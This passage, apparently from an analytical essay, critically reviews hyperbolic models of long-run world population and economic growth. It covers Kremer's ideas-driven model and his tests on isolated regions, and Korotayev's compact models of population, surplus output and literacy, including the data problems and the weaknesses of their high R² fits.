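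Economists had defended the data before Guinnane wrote. Ashraf and Galor called the atlas and Maddison's figures "unparalleled" and noted that the field treats them as standard. In their study of the potato's effect on population, Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian argued that random errors in the population figures would not bias their results, because population was the outcome they were trying to explain. Guinnane replies that the errors are not random. For example, McEvedy and Jones rounded small populations to the nearest 100,000 and large ones to the nearest 5 million, so the size of the error depends on the population.

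Not all of these problems affect hyperbolic fits, which use one world total for each date. Dividing regions into countries doesn't change the total, and rounding 170 million to the nearest 5 million changes it by at most 1.5%. Borrowed growth rates matter more, because errors normally cancel when many countries are added up, but not if the same guess was used for a dozen of them.

Guinnane also shows that the atlas can be far off even for a well-documented country. McEvedy and Jones estimate that the population of England and Wales grew by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, but E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield, working from parish registers, estimate that it shrank by 0.07% a year. Guinnane concludes that historians should do more work like Wrigley and Schofield's, so he is more hopeful than Caldwell and Schindlmayr.

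Federico and Tena-Junguito provide the best evidence for the existing world totals. They rebuilt the figures for 1800 to 1938 country by country, using censuses, population registers and specialist studies where they could, and concluded that the older benchmark figures capture the long-run trend fairly well. But their total for Africa in 1800 is 63% higher than McEvedy and Jones's, and it too depends on working backwards from the mid-20th century. They found too few sources to go back before 1800, so they cannot answer Guinnane's objection for earlier centuries, where it is strongest.

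### Could bad data create the acceleration?

Random errors would tend to hide the hyperbolic pattern, in which larger populations grow faster. If the estimate for one date is too low, the population looks smaller than it was and its growth after that date looks faster, which is the opposite of the pattern. An error of the same percentage at every date does not affect growth rates. Roodman warns that filling gaps by interpolation makes a series look as if it contains more information than it does.

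An error can create acceleration only if it shrinks or disappears late in the series. De Long's preferred GWP series contains a deliberate adjustment that works this way. He reasoned that standard measures miss the value of new kinds of goods, and "somewhat arbitrarily" added a further fourfold increase in income per person since 1800. This raises the growth rate of world output between 1800 and 1990 from about 2.0% to 2.7% a year and leaves growth before 1800 unchanged. Roodman rejects the adjustment because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800. De Long also published a version without it, so anyone using his data needs to say which series they chose.

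The apparent acceleration in population growth between the 18th and 19th centuries also depends on the estimate for 1800. Federico and Tena-Junguito put the world total at just over 1 billion, compared with McEvedy and Jones's 900 million. The higher figure reduces growth in the 19th century from 0.59% to 0.46% a year. Most estimates for the 18th century are around 0.4%, so much of the acceleration disappears. Growth was also uneven, falling to 0.08% a year between 1850 and 1870, when the Taiping civil war devastated China, then rising to 0.84% between 1871 and 1913.

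Revisions of this size can move a predicted singularity by decades. The straight line through 1/population in 1800 and 1900 reaches zero in about 2024 with Kremer's figures and in about 2071 with Federico and Tena-Junguito's, although the two sources differ by only about 13% for one of those years and 1% for the other. A line through only two points is unusually sensitive to such revisions, and a fit to a longer series would move less.

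Newer releases have improved the ancient figures less. Baselight's *History Database Of The Global Environment* says that version 3.3 of HYDE replaces the 2017 version and updates its population estimates. Early evidence is still scarce, however. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has revised incomes for particular countries and regions. Roodman used its revisions for Western Europe but kept Maddison's 2010 figures for the world, because the project's updates did not include new global totals.

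Population growth must have accelerated, even if the long-run figures are very poor. If population had always grown at Federico and Tena-Junguito's 19th-century rate of 0.46% a year, counting back from 1 billion people in 1800 would leave only two alive in about 2550 BCE, when Egyptians were building the Great Pyramid. Growth must therefore have been much slower for most of human history. But the ancient figures are too weak to show whether it sped up smoothly or in a few separate steps.

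## Why would a larger population grow faster, and did Kremer's tests bear this out?

Von Foerster and colleagues offered an explanation based on coalitions, but it didn't show why growth should rise with population in any particular proportion. Kremer showed that the growth rate would be proportional to population if technology limits how many people the land can support and more people have more ideas, two assumptions that economists already used. He tested this result on a million years of population estimates and on a handful of societies that rising seas had cut off from one another.

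### From ideas to people

In Kremer's model, output Y depends on technology A, population p and land T:

Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

Land is fixed, so he sets T to 1. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. Dividing output by the population p gives income per person, A·p^(α−1). Because α − 1 is negative, income per person falls as the population grows if land and technology stay the same. If α is two-thirds, doubling the population cuts income per person by about a fifth.

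The Malthusian assumption is that population grows when income per person is above some level m and shrinks when it is below. The simple version of the model makes this adjustment instant, so income always equals m. Setting A·p^(α−1) equal to m and solving for p gives

p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, the outer exponent is 3, so doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people at the same income per person.

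Technology in turn depends on people. Each person has the same chance of a useful idea however many others there are, and everyone can use the idea once somebody has had it. If g is the average contribution per person, technology grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = g·p

This step relies on ideas being nonrival. Twice as many people can make twice as many ploughs, but they also need twice as many, so ploughs per person stay the same. If they have twice as many ideas, everyone gets all of them. (In a footnote Kremer mentions a character in the *Mary Tyler Moore Show* who wanted six children because one of them might work out how to end overpopulation.)

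Taking logarithms of the equation for p and differentiating shows that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting g·p in place of the growth rate of technology then gives

(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)]·p

This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect, B, of exactly 1. Multiplying both sides by p shows that the number of people added each year is proportional to p². *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says the model explains very convincingly why this was so for most of history.

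The equation applies to any group of people who can learn from one another, even very slowly, which for most purposes means the whole world. So it doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but had access to technologies invented by at least as many people.

### Geniuses, pressure and logarithms

Most of the ideas in Kremer's explanation were decades old. Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, argued that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. He also noticed that innovation is concentrated in cities, and thought that closer contact and greater specialisation make each person more inventive. In 1965 the economist Ester Boserup proposed instead that a growing population adopts new farming methods because the old ones can no longer feed it. Kremer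 preferred Kuznets's explanation. If hardship drives invention, he argued, rising incomes should have slowed it, but over most of history incomes and the pace of technological change rose together.

Ronald Lee's 1988 model combined the Malthusian limit with an effect of population on technology. Kremer describes that effect as Boserup's, and Roodman describes it as Kuznets's. Both readings are possible because, in the equation, technology improves faster when there are more people, whatever their reasons for inventing things.

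Lee's model has no singularity because it uses logarithms where Kremer's uses powers. Each doubling of population doubles the growth rate of technology in Kremer's simple model, but adds a fixed amount to that rate in Lee's. There are about ten doublings between a million people and a billion, so the growth rate rises about a thousandfold in Kremer's model and by ten equal steps in Lee's. If the growth rate of population p is proportional to log p, then log p grows exponentially and p grows as a double exponential, which stays finite at any finite time.

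The idea that more people have more ideas gives no reason to prefer either form. Kremer says that he and Lee both chose restrictive forms to keep their models tractable. The singularity therefore comes as much from a choice made for mathematical convenience as from the economics.

### If ideas get harder to find

The simple model also assumes that each idea improves technology by a fixed percentage. Following the economist Charles Jones, Kremer relaxes this with a more general equation:

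dA/dt = g·p^ψ·A^φ

The exponent ψ is above 1 if people in larger populations stimulate one another, and below 1 if they waste effort on the same discoveries. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further research. At φ = 1 an idea adds a fixed percentage to technology, at φ = 0 it adds a fixed amount, and at negative values each advance makes the next one smaller. Repeating the derivation gives

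B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

The table shows some cases with α at two-thirds.

| Assumption about research | ψ | φ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each idea adds a fixed amount | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Values chosen to match both ancient and modern growth | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Technology accelerates by itself | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| φ from US research, 1930–2015 | 1 | −2.1 | −0.03 |

The singularity can remain even if ideas become much harder to find, because each advance also feeds more people, who have more ideas. With ψ at 1, B stays positive as long as φ is above −2. The φ in the last row, which Roodman takes from Bloom and colleagues (2020), is just below −2. But the result depends heavily on land's share of output. If production also uses capital and land's share is a tenth instead of a third, the same φ gives a B of about 0.69. Estimates from modern American research may also be a poor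 guide to how people made early discoveries such as irrigation.

The row in which technology accelerates by itself is the most awkward for Kremer, since it produces the same population curve without any contribution from population. He rejects it on modern evidence. With φ at 4, a doubling of technology makes its growth rate eight times higher, but technology roughly doubled after the Second World War and its growth rate rose nowhere near that much. He concedes that φ might have been about 4 until recently and then fallen, but finds this implausible, because one innovation should be more likely to lead to another under systematic science than it was under tinkering. This is a reasonable argument, though it uses evidence from the 20th century to settle a question about the hundred centuries before it.

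Kremer also lets research productivity rise with income, which helps explain why some poor and populous countries, such as India and China, produced little research for their size. A baby boom then adds potential inventors but makes everyone poorer. With land's share at a third, total research falls only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. With capital in the model and land's share at a tenth, it would have to rise faster than the seventh power. Over centuries the loss of income disappears, because population grows only as better technology lets more people live at income m. A further version lets population adjust gradually, so that incomes eventually rise and birth rates fall.

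### A million years in one regression

For the main test, Kremer took 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990 and regressed each period's population growth rate on the population at its start. Under his model, the fitted line should slope upwards from zero, whereas it would be flat and above zero if technology had grown independently of population.

The slope was 0.524 percentage points of annual growth for each billion people, with a standard error of 0.026, and the intercept was indistinguishable from zero. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Kremer also ran a version that gave longer periods more weight, because random shocks should average out over them. The slope barely changed, at 0.504, but the share of variation explained dropped to 62%. Three other compilations of world population gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82, although such compilations tend to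 borrow from one another.

Kremer argues that the match between population and its growth rate is more than the correlation found between almost any two things that rise over time. When he uses the calendar year in place of population, it explains almost nothing, because growth rates rose at an ever faster pace. He also defends his main source, the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, against the suspicion that its compilers built his result into their guesses. They believed that population jumped after great inventions and then levelled off, and where they filled gaps with exponential curves, they made his pattern harder to find.

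The 92% is still less impressive than it sounds, because most of the variation in growth rates comes from the last two centuries. For nine of the periods, the table compares actual growth with the growth implied by the slope of 0.524 and the population at the start of the period.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth implied by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
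| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 | 0.069% | 0.004% |
| 1000–500 BCE | 50 | 0.139% | 0.026% |
| 1–200 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 400–600 | 190 | 0.026% | 0.100% |
| 1000–1100 | 265 | 0.189% | 0.139% |
| 1500–1600 | 425 | 0.249% | 0.223% |
| 1800–1850 | 900 | 0.575% | 0.472% |
| 1950–1960 | 2,516 | 1.823% | 1.318% |

The rule fits the last four rows fairly well. But between 5000 and 500 BCE, population grew 4 to 19 times faster than the rule predicts, and in every period between the years 1 and 1000 it grew more slowly than predicted. These errors hardly affect the regression, because a gap of 0.07 percentage points is small compared with modern growth rates.

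Kremer noticed signs of a break around 200 BCE and suggested that people were still settling new land before then. To show that the pattern is older than the Industrial Revolution, he compared averages over very long spans. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. This is good evidence that growth accelerated, but weaker evidence that the growth rate was proportional to population, because between the last two spans the rate doubled while average population rose more than tenfold.

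He then estimated the exponent by fitting growth to a constant plus a multiple of p^B. With longer periods weighted more heavily, B was 1.03 (standard error 0.081) for the full series and 1.22 (0.112) for the series ending in 1960, which leaves out the later slowdown. For the unweighted estimates, the paper reports 1.43 for the full series and 0.91 for the shorter one, but these are almost certainly swapped, because the 1.43 curve would have population growing by more than 3% a year in the 1980s, when it actually grew by 1.8%. Kremer advises caution about all four estimates, since quite different exponents fit nearly as well. Roodman also objects that the regression's error term doesn't describe a consistent random process.

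Whether B is above zero matters more than whether it is exactly 1. A comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objects that the essay mainly tests, and rejects, B = 1. Rejecting B = 1 would count against the simple model but not against hyperbolic growth in general.

Kremer does more damage to the case for a singularity when he briefly reports that an exponential function of the calendar year, with a suitable constant, can "drive out" population as an explanation of growth rates. He sets this aside because few economic variables grew exponentially for so long. But if the growth rate rises exponentially with time, population follows a double exponential, the kind of curve Lee's model produces. We therefore can't use Kremer's data to distinguish a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date from one that never does.

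### Lands that the sea cut off

Data for the world as a whole can't show that population caused the acceleration, because there is no less populous world to compare it with. As the nearest substitute, Kremer compared regions that became isolated in prehistory. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice caps raised the sea over several land bridges, and people in the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island lost nearly all contact with one another. If these regions began with similar technology and equally dense populations, the larger ones had more people and, by his theory, should have advanced faster.

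In 1500, soon after Columbus, the regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians, on an island slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked even the Australians' boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. They had once made bone needles, but lost the skill. The people of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

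Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island would make it 1 in 120. He also used the model to predict population densities, choosing the strength of the population effect so that the prediction for the Old World matched its actual density.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
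|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly gives Australia and Tasmania similar densities, even though Australia has more than 100 times as much land. But its density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the atlas's figure, which is already at the low end of the available estimates.

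A bigger problem with the calibration is that it predicts a singularity that should already have happened. Matching the Old World takes a population effect of 3.35 percentage points of growth per billion people, more than six times the slope from the long series. With an effect that large, the Old World's population of 407 million in 1500 would have been growing by about 1.4% a year and would have become infinite in about 1573. Kremer calls his assumptions heroic and suggests several changes, such as starting with 10 million people instead of 4 million. Treating the world as one unit with that larger starting population lowers the effect to 0.85 points, which still puts the singularity in the late 18th century. The regions are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

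Even the direction of the effect is inferred from very few cases. The odds of 1 in 24 are correct only if, without a population effect, every order would be equally likely. But large lands differ from small ones in other ways that could have helped their inhabitants. Ashraf and Galor, following Jared Diamond, attribute early farming to climate, the size and orientation of continents, and the number of wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. If the Old World led because it had wheat and cattle, the ranking would be the same even without a population effect.

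Australia and Tasmania make a cleaner comparison, since their peoples were neighbours who probably had the same tools when rising seas separated them. Kremer also cites Britain, which lost its land bridge around 5500 BCE and fell behind the rest of Europe. Immigrants brought farming to Britain about 1,500 years later. Differences between continents can't easily explain either example. Both fit the view that people advance faster when they can learn from more people, though they are only two cases.

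### Did better technology mean more people or richer people?

Separate evidence supports the Malthusian half of the model. Ashraf and Galor note that Kremer assumed this half without testing whether better technology led to larger populations or whether it left incomes unchanged. They tested both predictions across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, using the time since people in each country took up farming as a measure of technology.

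Their most direct comparison covers the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500. Countries that had been farming 1% longer had, on average, 1.34% more people per square kilometre but only 0.16% more income per person, and the effect on income was not statistically different from zero. Countries whose land was 1% more productive had 0.58% more people per square kilometre and 0.04% more income per person.

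Something else, such as better education, might have produced both early farming and dense settlement. To address this, Ashraf and Galor predicted when farming began in each region from the number of domesticable species that lived there in prehistory. In the 96 countries with suitable data, this raised the estimated effect of earlier farming on density in 1500 from 1.39% to 2.08%. They also found that countries whose technology improved more between 1000 BCE and the year 1 became more densely populated over the next thousand years, with little difference in income.

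The evidence on income is thinner than the evidence on density. The sample has so few countries that the margin of error for 1500 allows an effect on income of up to about 0.4%, and Guinnane's objections to the population figures apply here too. Still, the effect on density is much larger than the effect on income, as the Malthusian assumption requires.

This evidence supports only the step from technology to population. Ashraf and Galor point out that their predictions would be the same if technology had improved for reasons unrelated to population. Support for the other step, from population to technology, depends on the long series and the isolated regions.

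### What else grew with population

Collins and his co-authors (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, add evolution to Kremer's model. They note that average human brain volume rose from about 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over a million years. In their model, a larger population produces more mutations, some of which make people more inventive, so ideas per person rise along with the number of people. The population also recovers faster from disasters. If a change of climate shrinks the population in Kremer's model, growth falls back to its rate when the population was last that small. In theirs, growth is faster than that because the survivors are more inventive than their ancestors were.

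Evolution would also make growth per head of population rise over time. In Kremer's data, however, this measure was highest between 5000 and 500 BCE and much lower in the following thousand years, so evolution can't explain the main departures from his rule. Collins also finds that by the time population explodes, further evolution adds almost nothing to the acceleration.

Institutions are another possible explanation. Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, traces the modern population explosion to much older changes in how families formed and passed on resources within larger, more hierarchical societies. These changes allowed the number of people the land could support to rise along with population. On this view, population size still matters, but so do the social arrangements that made the additional people productive.

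Density is harder to separate from population size. *Population, Population Density, and Technological Change* adds density to Kremer's model and reports that this explains the data better. World totals can't separate the two effects, because land area hardly changes and density therefore rises in step with population. The isolated regions might, since Kremer assumes that they all began with the same density. If density drove invention, as Boserup thought, they should have advanced at the same pace at first, and the larger ones would have had no reason to pull ahead. But the assumption is doubtful, as Kremer himself thinks Australia probably began with a lower density than the others.

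Kremer's general answer to such rival explanations is that someone could no doubt construct another one for the long series, and perhaps for the isolated regions too, but that his own follows from a theory economists had already accepted for other reasons. This is a good argument against explanations built to fit the data. It is much weaker against Lee's model, in which larger populations also improve their technology faster but there is no singularity.

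## How do Korotayev's compact models link population, output and literacy?

In Kremer's simple model, income per person never changes, so output can only grow as fast as population. Over the last few centuries, output has grown much faster than population. The anthropologist Andrey Korotayev, the applied mathematician Artemy Malkov and their colleague Daria Khaltourina built a series of "compact" models on Kremer's two assumptions. The simplest describes only population and technology, and later versions add output and then literacy.

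### A ceiling that technology raises

Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, started with population N and technology K:

dN/dt = a(bK − N)N

dK/dt = cNK

Here bK is the number of people the Earth can support with the technology of the time. If technology did not change, the first equation would give a logistic curve that levels off at bK. But the second equation makes bK grow at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people.

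Korotayev set a and b to 1 and counted people in tens of billions. Population then settles at 1/(1+c) of the ceiling, the only fraction at which N and K grow at the same percentage rate. With his modern values of c, this fraction is about 95%. The shared growth rate is cN, so population follows a simple hyperbola.

He chose c separately for each period by least squares. The last column of the table gives the singularity date that follows from solving the smooth equations with his constants.

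| Period | Population at start | c | R² | Implied singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BCE | 4 million | 0.32 | 0.964 | about 240 BCE |
| 500 BCE–1962 | 100 million | 0.041 | 0.9966 | about 2040 |
| 1650–1962 | 545 million | 0.051 | 0.9978 | about 2025 |

The two later values of c are fairly close to each other and to Kremer's estimate. A c of 0.051 means 0.51 percentage points of annual growth for each billion people, and Kremer's regression gave 0.524. The value for prehistory is nearly eight times that of the next period, and at that value population would have become infinite in the third or second century BCE. Korotayev takes the drop in c as a sign that the world system changed radically in the first millennium BCE. It could equally mean that no single hyperbola fits both periods, as the early departures from Kremer's rule also suggest.

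### Surplus output and the 2005 "doomsday"

Nobody has long-run data on the level of technology. In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, Korotayev and Malkov therefore replaced it with something that Maddison's figures do cover. They define the surplus S as income per person minus m, the income at which population neither grows nor shrinks. World output G is then (m + S)N, and the model is

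dN/dt = aSN

dS/dt = bNS

In the first equation, population grows faster when people have a larger surplus. Korotayev and Malkov argue that between about $440 and $3,500 a year, extra income sharply reduced deaths without reducing births. Across the periods from 1 to 1973 CE, the correlation between the surplus and the population growth rate is 0.96.

To derive the second equation, suppose technology improves at a steady percentage rate. Population grows in response and lowers income, but never fully catches up with technology, so income settles somewhat above m. This lasting surplus, S, is proportional to the growth rate of technology. Kremer assumes that this rate is proportional to population, so S should be proportional to N. If S equals kN, it must grow k times as fast as N, which gives the second equation with b = ka.

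The hyperbolas follow in a few lines. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dN/dS = a/b, so N and S rise together along a straight line. If that line passes through zero, S = (b/a)N, and the first equation becomes

dN/dt = bN²

N = 1/[b(t_c − t)]

Population therefore follows a simple hyperbola. The total surplus, SN, is proportional to N², so it follows a quadratic hyperbola with the same singularity date.

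Korotayev and Malkov found both shapes in Maddison's estimates for 1 to 1973. A simple hyperbola accounts for 99.91% of the variation in population, and a quadratic hyperbola for 99.86% of the variation in GWP. In billions of 1990 dollars, the second curve is

G = 17,355,487/(2005.56 − t)²

Korotayev remarks in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* that, with these figures, von Foerster and his colleagues could also have predicted an "economic doomsday" on Saturday, 23 July 2005. Maddison published the figures only in 2001. The prediction was a joke in the style of the 1960 paper. The curve had already failed by 2000, for which it gives $561 trillion, more than seven times world output in 2019. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* dismisses the date's closeness to the 2008 financial crisis as a coincidence.

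The proportionality between S and N is less secure than the derivation suggests. Korotayev and Malkov estimate b/a at 0.96, with N in millions and S in dollars. The 231 million people of the year 1 would then need a surplus of about $222 each, but the simulation starts with $4.23. That figure is what remains of Maddison's $444 after subtracting an assumed m of $440. With Maddison's own subsistence figure of $400, the surplus would be ten times as large. According to Golosovsky's *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* (2010), the surplus equalled m in about 1870. Starting from $4.23, it would have grown a hundredfold since the year 1, while population grew five- or sixfold.

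The constants that Korotayev and Malkov print for their simulation also contain an error. With them, the solution to the equations reaches infinity in about 1601, so the printed constants cannot have produced the published graph, which runs smoothly to 1973.

Golosovsky removes the singularity with a small change to the economics, making the first equation logistic with a ceiling equal to the number of people that total output could keep at subsistence. The population growth rate then levels off as the surplus rises, and neither N nor S becomes infinite on any date. This version adds no parameters and matches the relation between surplus and population until about 1960, but it underestimates the population growth rate once there are more than 2 billion people.

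### Literacy and the way off the curve

Once world income per person passed about $3,000, in the 1960s and 1970s, the link between surplus and population growth first vanished and then reversed. The third model, which Korotaev, Malkov and Khalturina (2005) circulated as *Mathematical model of world population, economics, technology and education grouth*, deals with this by adding L, the share of people who can read:

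dN/dt = aSN(1 − L)

dS/dt = bNS

dL/dt = cSL(1 − L)

When almost nobody can read, 1 − L is close to 1 and population behaves as in the two-equation model. As literacy becomes nearly universal, 1 − L approaches 0 and the surplus stops producing population growth. The reasoning is that educated women have fewer children, although literacy rose alongside other changes that also reduce fertility. Literacy follows an S-shaped curve and spreads faster when there is more surplus to pay for schools.

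Graber (2008), reviewing *Introduction to Social Macrodynamics* (2006) by Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina, finds this addition ingenious. Korotayev and his co-authors argue that the fastest population growth required a level of economic development that was impossible without widespread literacy, and that by the time growth peaked, enough women could read for fertility to start falling.

Postnikov (2015), in *Analytical properties of a three-compartmental dynamical demographic model*, worked out what the equations imply without simulating them. Dividing the third by the first cancels both S and 1 − L and leaves

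L = λN^(c/a)

where λ depends on the starting values. Literacy is thus tied to population, and population stops growing when L reaches 1. The growth rate of the surplus, bN, then has an upper limit as well, so S can grow no faster than exponentially and the singularity disappears.

The same formula determines the final population decades in advance. Korotayev and his colleagues used 1.32 for a/c. If half the world could read when there were 3 billion people, population would stop at 3 × 2^1.32, or about 7.5 billion. If only 40% could read, it would stop at about 10 billion. World population is already 8.3 billion and still growing, so a modest error in historical literacy rates can change whether the model is already ruled out.

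The model also reproduces the slowdown in population growth but not the slowdown in surplus growth. In Golosovsky's figures, the growth rate of the surplus peaked at about 4% a year when world population was around 3 billion, at the same time as the population growth rate, and then declined. In the model, it keeps rising until population levels off, then stays at its maximum.

### Earlier and parallel models

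Korotayev and Malkov credit a 1976 article by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, "Crisis around 2005 A.D.?", with first proposing the mechanism that Kremer later used. The physicist Sergei Kapitza took a less economic approach, treating humanity as a single evolving system in *Модель роста населения земли и предвидимое будущее цивилизации* ("A model of world population growth and the foreseeable future of civilisation"). In a simple hyperbola, the number of people added each year is C/(t_c − t)². Kapitza changed this to C/[(t_c − t)² + τ²], with τ equal to about 45 years, roughly a generation. The denominator never reaches zero, so growth peaks and population levels off. Golosovsky finds the result mathematically appealing but hard to justify. Podlazov, in *Глобальная демографическая теория* ("Global demographic theory"), attributes growth to "life-saving technologies", while Boris Dolgonosov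 and V. Naidenov attributed it to information in 2006. Kurkina and Kuretova (2013), in *Математические модели эволюции Мир-Системы* ("Mathematical models of the evolution of the World System"), model population and technology across space as well as time. Korotayev has since moved away from a single long curve. Malkov, Korotaev and Davydova (2022), in *World dynamics as an object of modeling*, describe agrarian societies before the 19th century as cyclical and find nearly hyperbolic growth only in the industrial period.

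### What an R² of 0.99 is worth

Korotayev and Malkov say that their models account for more than 99% of the variation in world population and output over almost two millennia. This figure is less impressive than it appears because, as with Kremer's 92%, a few recent values supply most of the variation. R² compares the curve's squared errors with the squared distances of the data from their average, so a curve that roughly fits the recent values will score well even if it fits the earlier ones badly.

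The table compares population figures with an exponential curve that doubles every 50 years and reaches 4 billion in 1974.

| Year | Population (millions) | Doubling every 50 years (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.005 |
| 1500 | 425 | 5.6 |
| 1800 | 900 | 359 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,434 |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 2,868 |
| 1974 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

This curve gives a population of zero in the year 1 and about 5,000 in 1000. Yet the squared correlation between the two columns, the measure Korotayev reports for his simulations, is 0.98. The last two dates contribute about two-thirds of the variation in population.

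The published fits have the same weakness. Korotayev and Malkov fitted both kinds of hyperbola to both series:

| Series and curve | R² | t_c | Curve in year 1 | Maddison's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, simple | 0.9991 | 2014 | 81 million | 231 million |
| Population, quadratic | 0.9963 | 2065 | 8 million | 231 million |
| GWP, simple | 0.9956 | 1987 | $115 billion | $103 billion |
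| GWP, quadratic | 0.9986 | 2006 | $4.4 billion | $103 billion |

All four curves have an R² above 0.995, but their singularity dates span 78 years. For GWP, the curve with the higher R² is more than twenty times too low in the year 1, while the rejected curve is close. This is because, in the model, only the surplus SN should follow a quadratic hyperbola. The rest of output, mN, should follow the same simple hyperbola as population, and it made up more than half of the total until about 1870. A quadratic curve for all of GWP therefore describes the last century of the data and extends it back over eighteen centuries where, under the model, it should not apply. The two preferred fits also have different singularity dates, 2014 and 2006, although population and surplus become infinite at the same time in the model.

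Fitting the logarithms instead would give an error of a given factor the same weight in every century. That would reveal the early errors but would not add evidence. Graber points out that neighbouring values in a time series depend on one another, which inflates both R² and statistical significance. He sees a sign of this in the book's graphs, where long runs of points lie on the same side of the curve. He also objects that Korotayev and his colleagues never systematically compared the hyperbola with serious alternatives.

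Korotayev and Malkov also use a test that avoids some of this, because it compares yearly changes rather than levels. If the two equations hold, the number of people added each year should be proportional to the yearly rise in the surplus. They find an R² of 0.92 for the periods between the year 1 and 1950, with an intercept close to zero. This is their best evidence for the model, but the reported statistics imply a sample of only eight periods. Maddison's figures also show income per person falling slightly between the years 1 and 1000, which contradicts the equations. For the year 1000, the paper uses a corrected figure based on work by the economist V. A. Meliantsev.

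### One curve, several causes

Even a perfect hyperbolic fit would not show what caused the growth, because different mechanisms can produce the same equation. Von Foerster's explanation relies on coalitions and Kremer's on inventors, but both make growth proportional to N². *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* derives the same equation without including technology.

Its starting point is the Theory of the Adjacent Possible, developed by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which new things arise as combinations of existing ones. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of things. For population, the model keeps only combinations of two, on the grounds that reproduction takes a pair. Among N people there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which for large N is almost exactly N²/2. If a constant fraction of pairs has a child each year, then

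dN/dt = νN²

where ν is a constant. As biology this is hard to believe. It implies that people have twice as many children each when there are twice as many people in the world, and it leaves out deaths. But the solution is the same simple hyperbola, so the population data fit it exactly as well as they fit Kremer's equation.

The model makes the growth of output (G) proportional to G times population (N). It then uses the observation that population has varied roughly as the square root of output, which makes growth proportional to G^(3/2) and gives a quadratic hyperbola. The model therefore derives this hyperbola by assuming a closely related empirical pattern. The paper also treats its population forecast as a success, although the equation gives an increase of about 120 million people a year from 2020, compared with an actual increase of about 75 million.

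Korotayev's own work helps show that a hyperbolic curve does not imply a particular cause. Markov and Korotayev reported hyperbolic growth in the diversity of marine animals, which a growing number of inventors cannot explain. Grinin, Markov and Korotayev (2014), in *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Evolutionary Macrotrends*, later applied one mathematical model to both human history and biological evolution.

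Evidence for a mechanism has to come from its intermediate steps. The surplus model can be tested this way more fully than the pair model because it predicts changes in income as well as population. It predicts that population grows faster as incomes rise. Maddison's figures for the centuries before 1973 could have contradicted this prediction, but they are consistent with it.

### Was the world one system?

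All these equations treat humanity as a single population that shares its inventions. Korotayev's model needs this assumption because a larger world population speeds up technology only if its regions share their inventions. Many historians and social scientists find the assumption absurd for any date before Columbus, and one of them, Yuri Shishkov, called his article on Kapitza's model "Demographic Adventures of a Physicist". Korotayev admits that he was suspicious at first for the same reason.

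Korotayev answers that most people did not live in isolation. By the first century CE, more than 90% of the world's population lived in a connected belt from the Mediterranean through the Middle East and India to China. Societies in this belt grew related crops, kept the same animals and used ploughs, iron tools and cavalry. Iron-working had spread from the Atlantic to the Pacific within a few centuries. Tasmania took no part in this, but its roughly 4,000 people made no difference to the world total. The historical sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein considered societies a world system only if they traded in bulk goods. Korotayev thinks the spread of useful innovations is enough, since that is all the equations require.

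Korotayev and Zinkina (2017), in *Systemic Boundary Issues in the Light of Mathematical Modeling of World-System Evolution*, turn this into the rule that societies belong to one system if an innovation made in any of them can reach all the others within a millennium. China joined the system in the third and second millennia BCE, when it adopted wheat, cattle, horses and bronze from the west. The Norse voyages did not bring America into the system, because no important technology crossed the ocean with them.

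Iron passes this test easily, but the crops that Korotayev and Zinkina describe do not. Farmers in south-west Asia domesticated wheat between 11,500 and 10,000 years ago, and it reached most of Europe only about 7,000 years ago. Rice was a crop in the lower Yangtze about 9,000 years ago, but it took more than 4,000 years to reach India and about 6,000 to reach the Near East. The case for a single system is therefore good from the first millennium BCE onwards but poor for the time of the first farmers. Korotayev also reasons in the opposite direction, inferring from hyperbolic growth between the 10th and 1st millennia BCE that most people already lived in one system. That argument is circular unless causes of the curve other than shared invention can be ruled out.

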